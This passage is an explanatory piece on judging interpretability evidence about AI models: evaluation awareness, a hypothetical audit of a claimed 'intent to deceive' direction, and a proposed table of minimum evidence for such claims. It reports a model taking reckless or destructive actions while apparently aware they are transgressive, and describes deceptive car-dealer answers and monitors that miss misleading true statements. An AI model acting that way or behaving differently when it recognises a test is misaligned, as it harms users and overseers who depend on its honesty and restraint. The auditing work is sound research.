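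The experiment gives Anthropic good reason not to rely on the original score of 0 per cent, because that decision requires only a plausible doubt. It supports Anthropic's more reassuring conclusion, that the model is fairly well aligned even without this awareness, less strongly, because the steering may have removed only part of the awareness and a better vector might uncover more misconduct. In an earlier version of the model, some vectors raised misconduct above Claude Sonnet 4's rate.

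Anthropic also steered against evaluation awareness in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. This usefully separates what the activations contain from how much it affects behaviour.

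The card for Claude Mythos 5 contains a stronger claim. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic writes that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". A feature that is active during such actions would show that the model's activations distinguish them from others. To show that the model recognises them as wrong, researchers would also have to rule out simpler explanations, such as a feature that responds to any mention of rules. A section of the card for Claude Opus 4.5 on the "internal conflation of roleplay with deception" suggests one such explanation for deception features.

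### Auditing a claim about deception

Suppose a developer reports that a direction at layer 28 of a 32-layer model encodes intent to deceive, and that steering against it cuts the share of deceptive answers from 60 to 15 per cent. The developer wants to release the model with this steering, use the direction to monitor for deception, and tell a regulator that the steering removes the intent to deceive. The experiment and all the numbers in this audit are invented.

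In the experiment, the model plays a car dealer and a customer asks, "Has this car been in an accident?" The prompt includes the car's record, which always shows an accident, so the lie is always "No". The developer subtracted the average activation before honest answers from the average activation before lies. The developer tried 32 layers and five strengths on 200 prompts, and reported the result for the best combination on those same prompts.

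The auditor first asks what replaced the lies.

| Answer | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 76 | 108 |
| Deceptive | 120 | 30 |
| Evasive | 4 | 48 |
| Garbled | 0 | 14 |

The intervention produces 90 fewer lies but only 32 more honest answers. The auditor then has the developer keep the layer and strength fixed and run 400 new prompts with different cars and customers. Deceptive answers fall from 61 to 24 per cent. The search had inflated the effect, but most of it remains.

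Next, the auditor reverses the question to "Is this car accident-free?", so that the lie becomes "Yes". This is a simple form of answer remapping. For comparison, the auditor tests an output-score edit that lowers the logit for "No" by a fixed amount.

| Edit | Deceptive answers when the lie is "No" | Deceptive answers when the lie is "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 59% |
| Steering at layer 28 | 24% | 88% |
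| Fixed offset against "No" | 25% | 87% |

The steering vector mainly makes the model say "Yes". It reduces lying for one wording of the question and increases it for the other, so the developer should not use it even as a practical safeguard. Tests on new prompts with the original wording did not reveal this problem.

The developer tries again, with equal numbers of both questions and a separate set of prompts for choosing the layer. The new vector comes from layer 14. On fresh prompts, it reduces the rate of lying from 61 to 38 per cent when the lie is "No" and from 59 to 37 per cent when it is "Yes". Honest answers make up most of the difference. A general preference for one word can't explain an improvement on both questions.

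This still does not show that the direction represents intent, because it might mark any statement that contradicts the information in the prompt. To distinguish the two explanations, the auditor chooses situations where they predict different results. The auditor then measures the activation along the direction on a scale where honest answers average 0 and the dealer's lies average 1.

| Situation | If it marks intent to deceive | If it marks false statements | Measured |
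|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer lies to a customer | High | High | 1.0 |
| Actor speaks a false line in a play | Low | High | 0.9 |
| Teacher writes wrong options for a quiz | Low | High | 0.8 |
| Dealer misleads a customer with a true statement | High | Low | 0.1 |

The results fit a direction that represents false statements much better than one that represents intent to deceive. Steering supports the same conclusion. When the developer subtracts the direction, the actor often corrects the false line, but the dealer who says only that the car "passed its last inspection" still doesn't mention the accident. A deception monitor that used this direction would flag false statements in plays and quizzes and miss true statements that mislead customers.

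Finally, the auditor repeats the experiment with 60 defensible combinations of vector, layer, grader and wording. Steering reduces false answers to both questions in 56 of them (93 per cent). That claim meets Mahale's criterion at a tolerance of 10 per cent but not at 5 per cent.

The developer can tell the regulator that subtracting the vector reduced false answers from about 60 to 38 per cent in tests on used-car questions, but not that it removes the intent to deceive. The release decision doesn't depend on the mechanism, because a dealer that gives false answers more than a third of the time is unacceptable anyway. Before working further on the vector, the developer should follow Google DeepMind's advice and try something simpler, such as an instruction to report the car's record accurately.

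### Minimum evidence for each type of claim

The requirements below are a proposed minimum. For every row, researchers should choose the layer, strength and vector using separate data from the data they report results on, and should list all outcomes, including garbled and evasive answers.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| A probe is useful for monitoring | Results on new sources of text, with false alarms calculated for a realistic frequency of the behaviour, and a comparison with a classifier that reads only the text |
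| An intervention changes behaviour | A run that confirms the code changes nothing when the edit is zero, and controls of the same size at the same place |
| Steering is a useful safeguard | Whole responses instead of first tokens, tests for side effects, comparisons with a prompt instruction and an edit to the output scores, and new tests for each model version |
| An activation carries a particular variable | Prompts for which moving the variable and copying the answer predict different outputs |
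| The network normally uses that variable here | Predictions that rival explanations do not share, a patch of the whole component, and the same search on a random network and for a false hypothesis |
| This is the circuit for a task | Good performance on each kind of prompt, the same conclusion from nearly all defensible analyses, and a search for other circuits that work equally well |
| A safeguard will work against new attacks | Tests by people who know about the safeguard and try to defeat it, followed by monitoring in use |
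| A model lacks a dangerous trait | Success at finding the trait in models where other researchers have planted it, an upper limit on the miss rate, and evidence that the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test |
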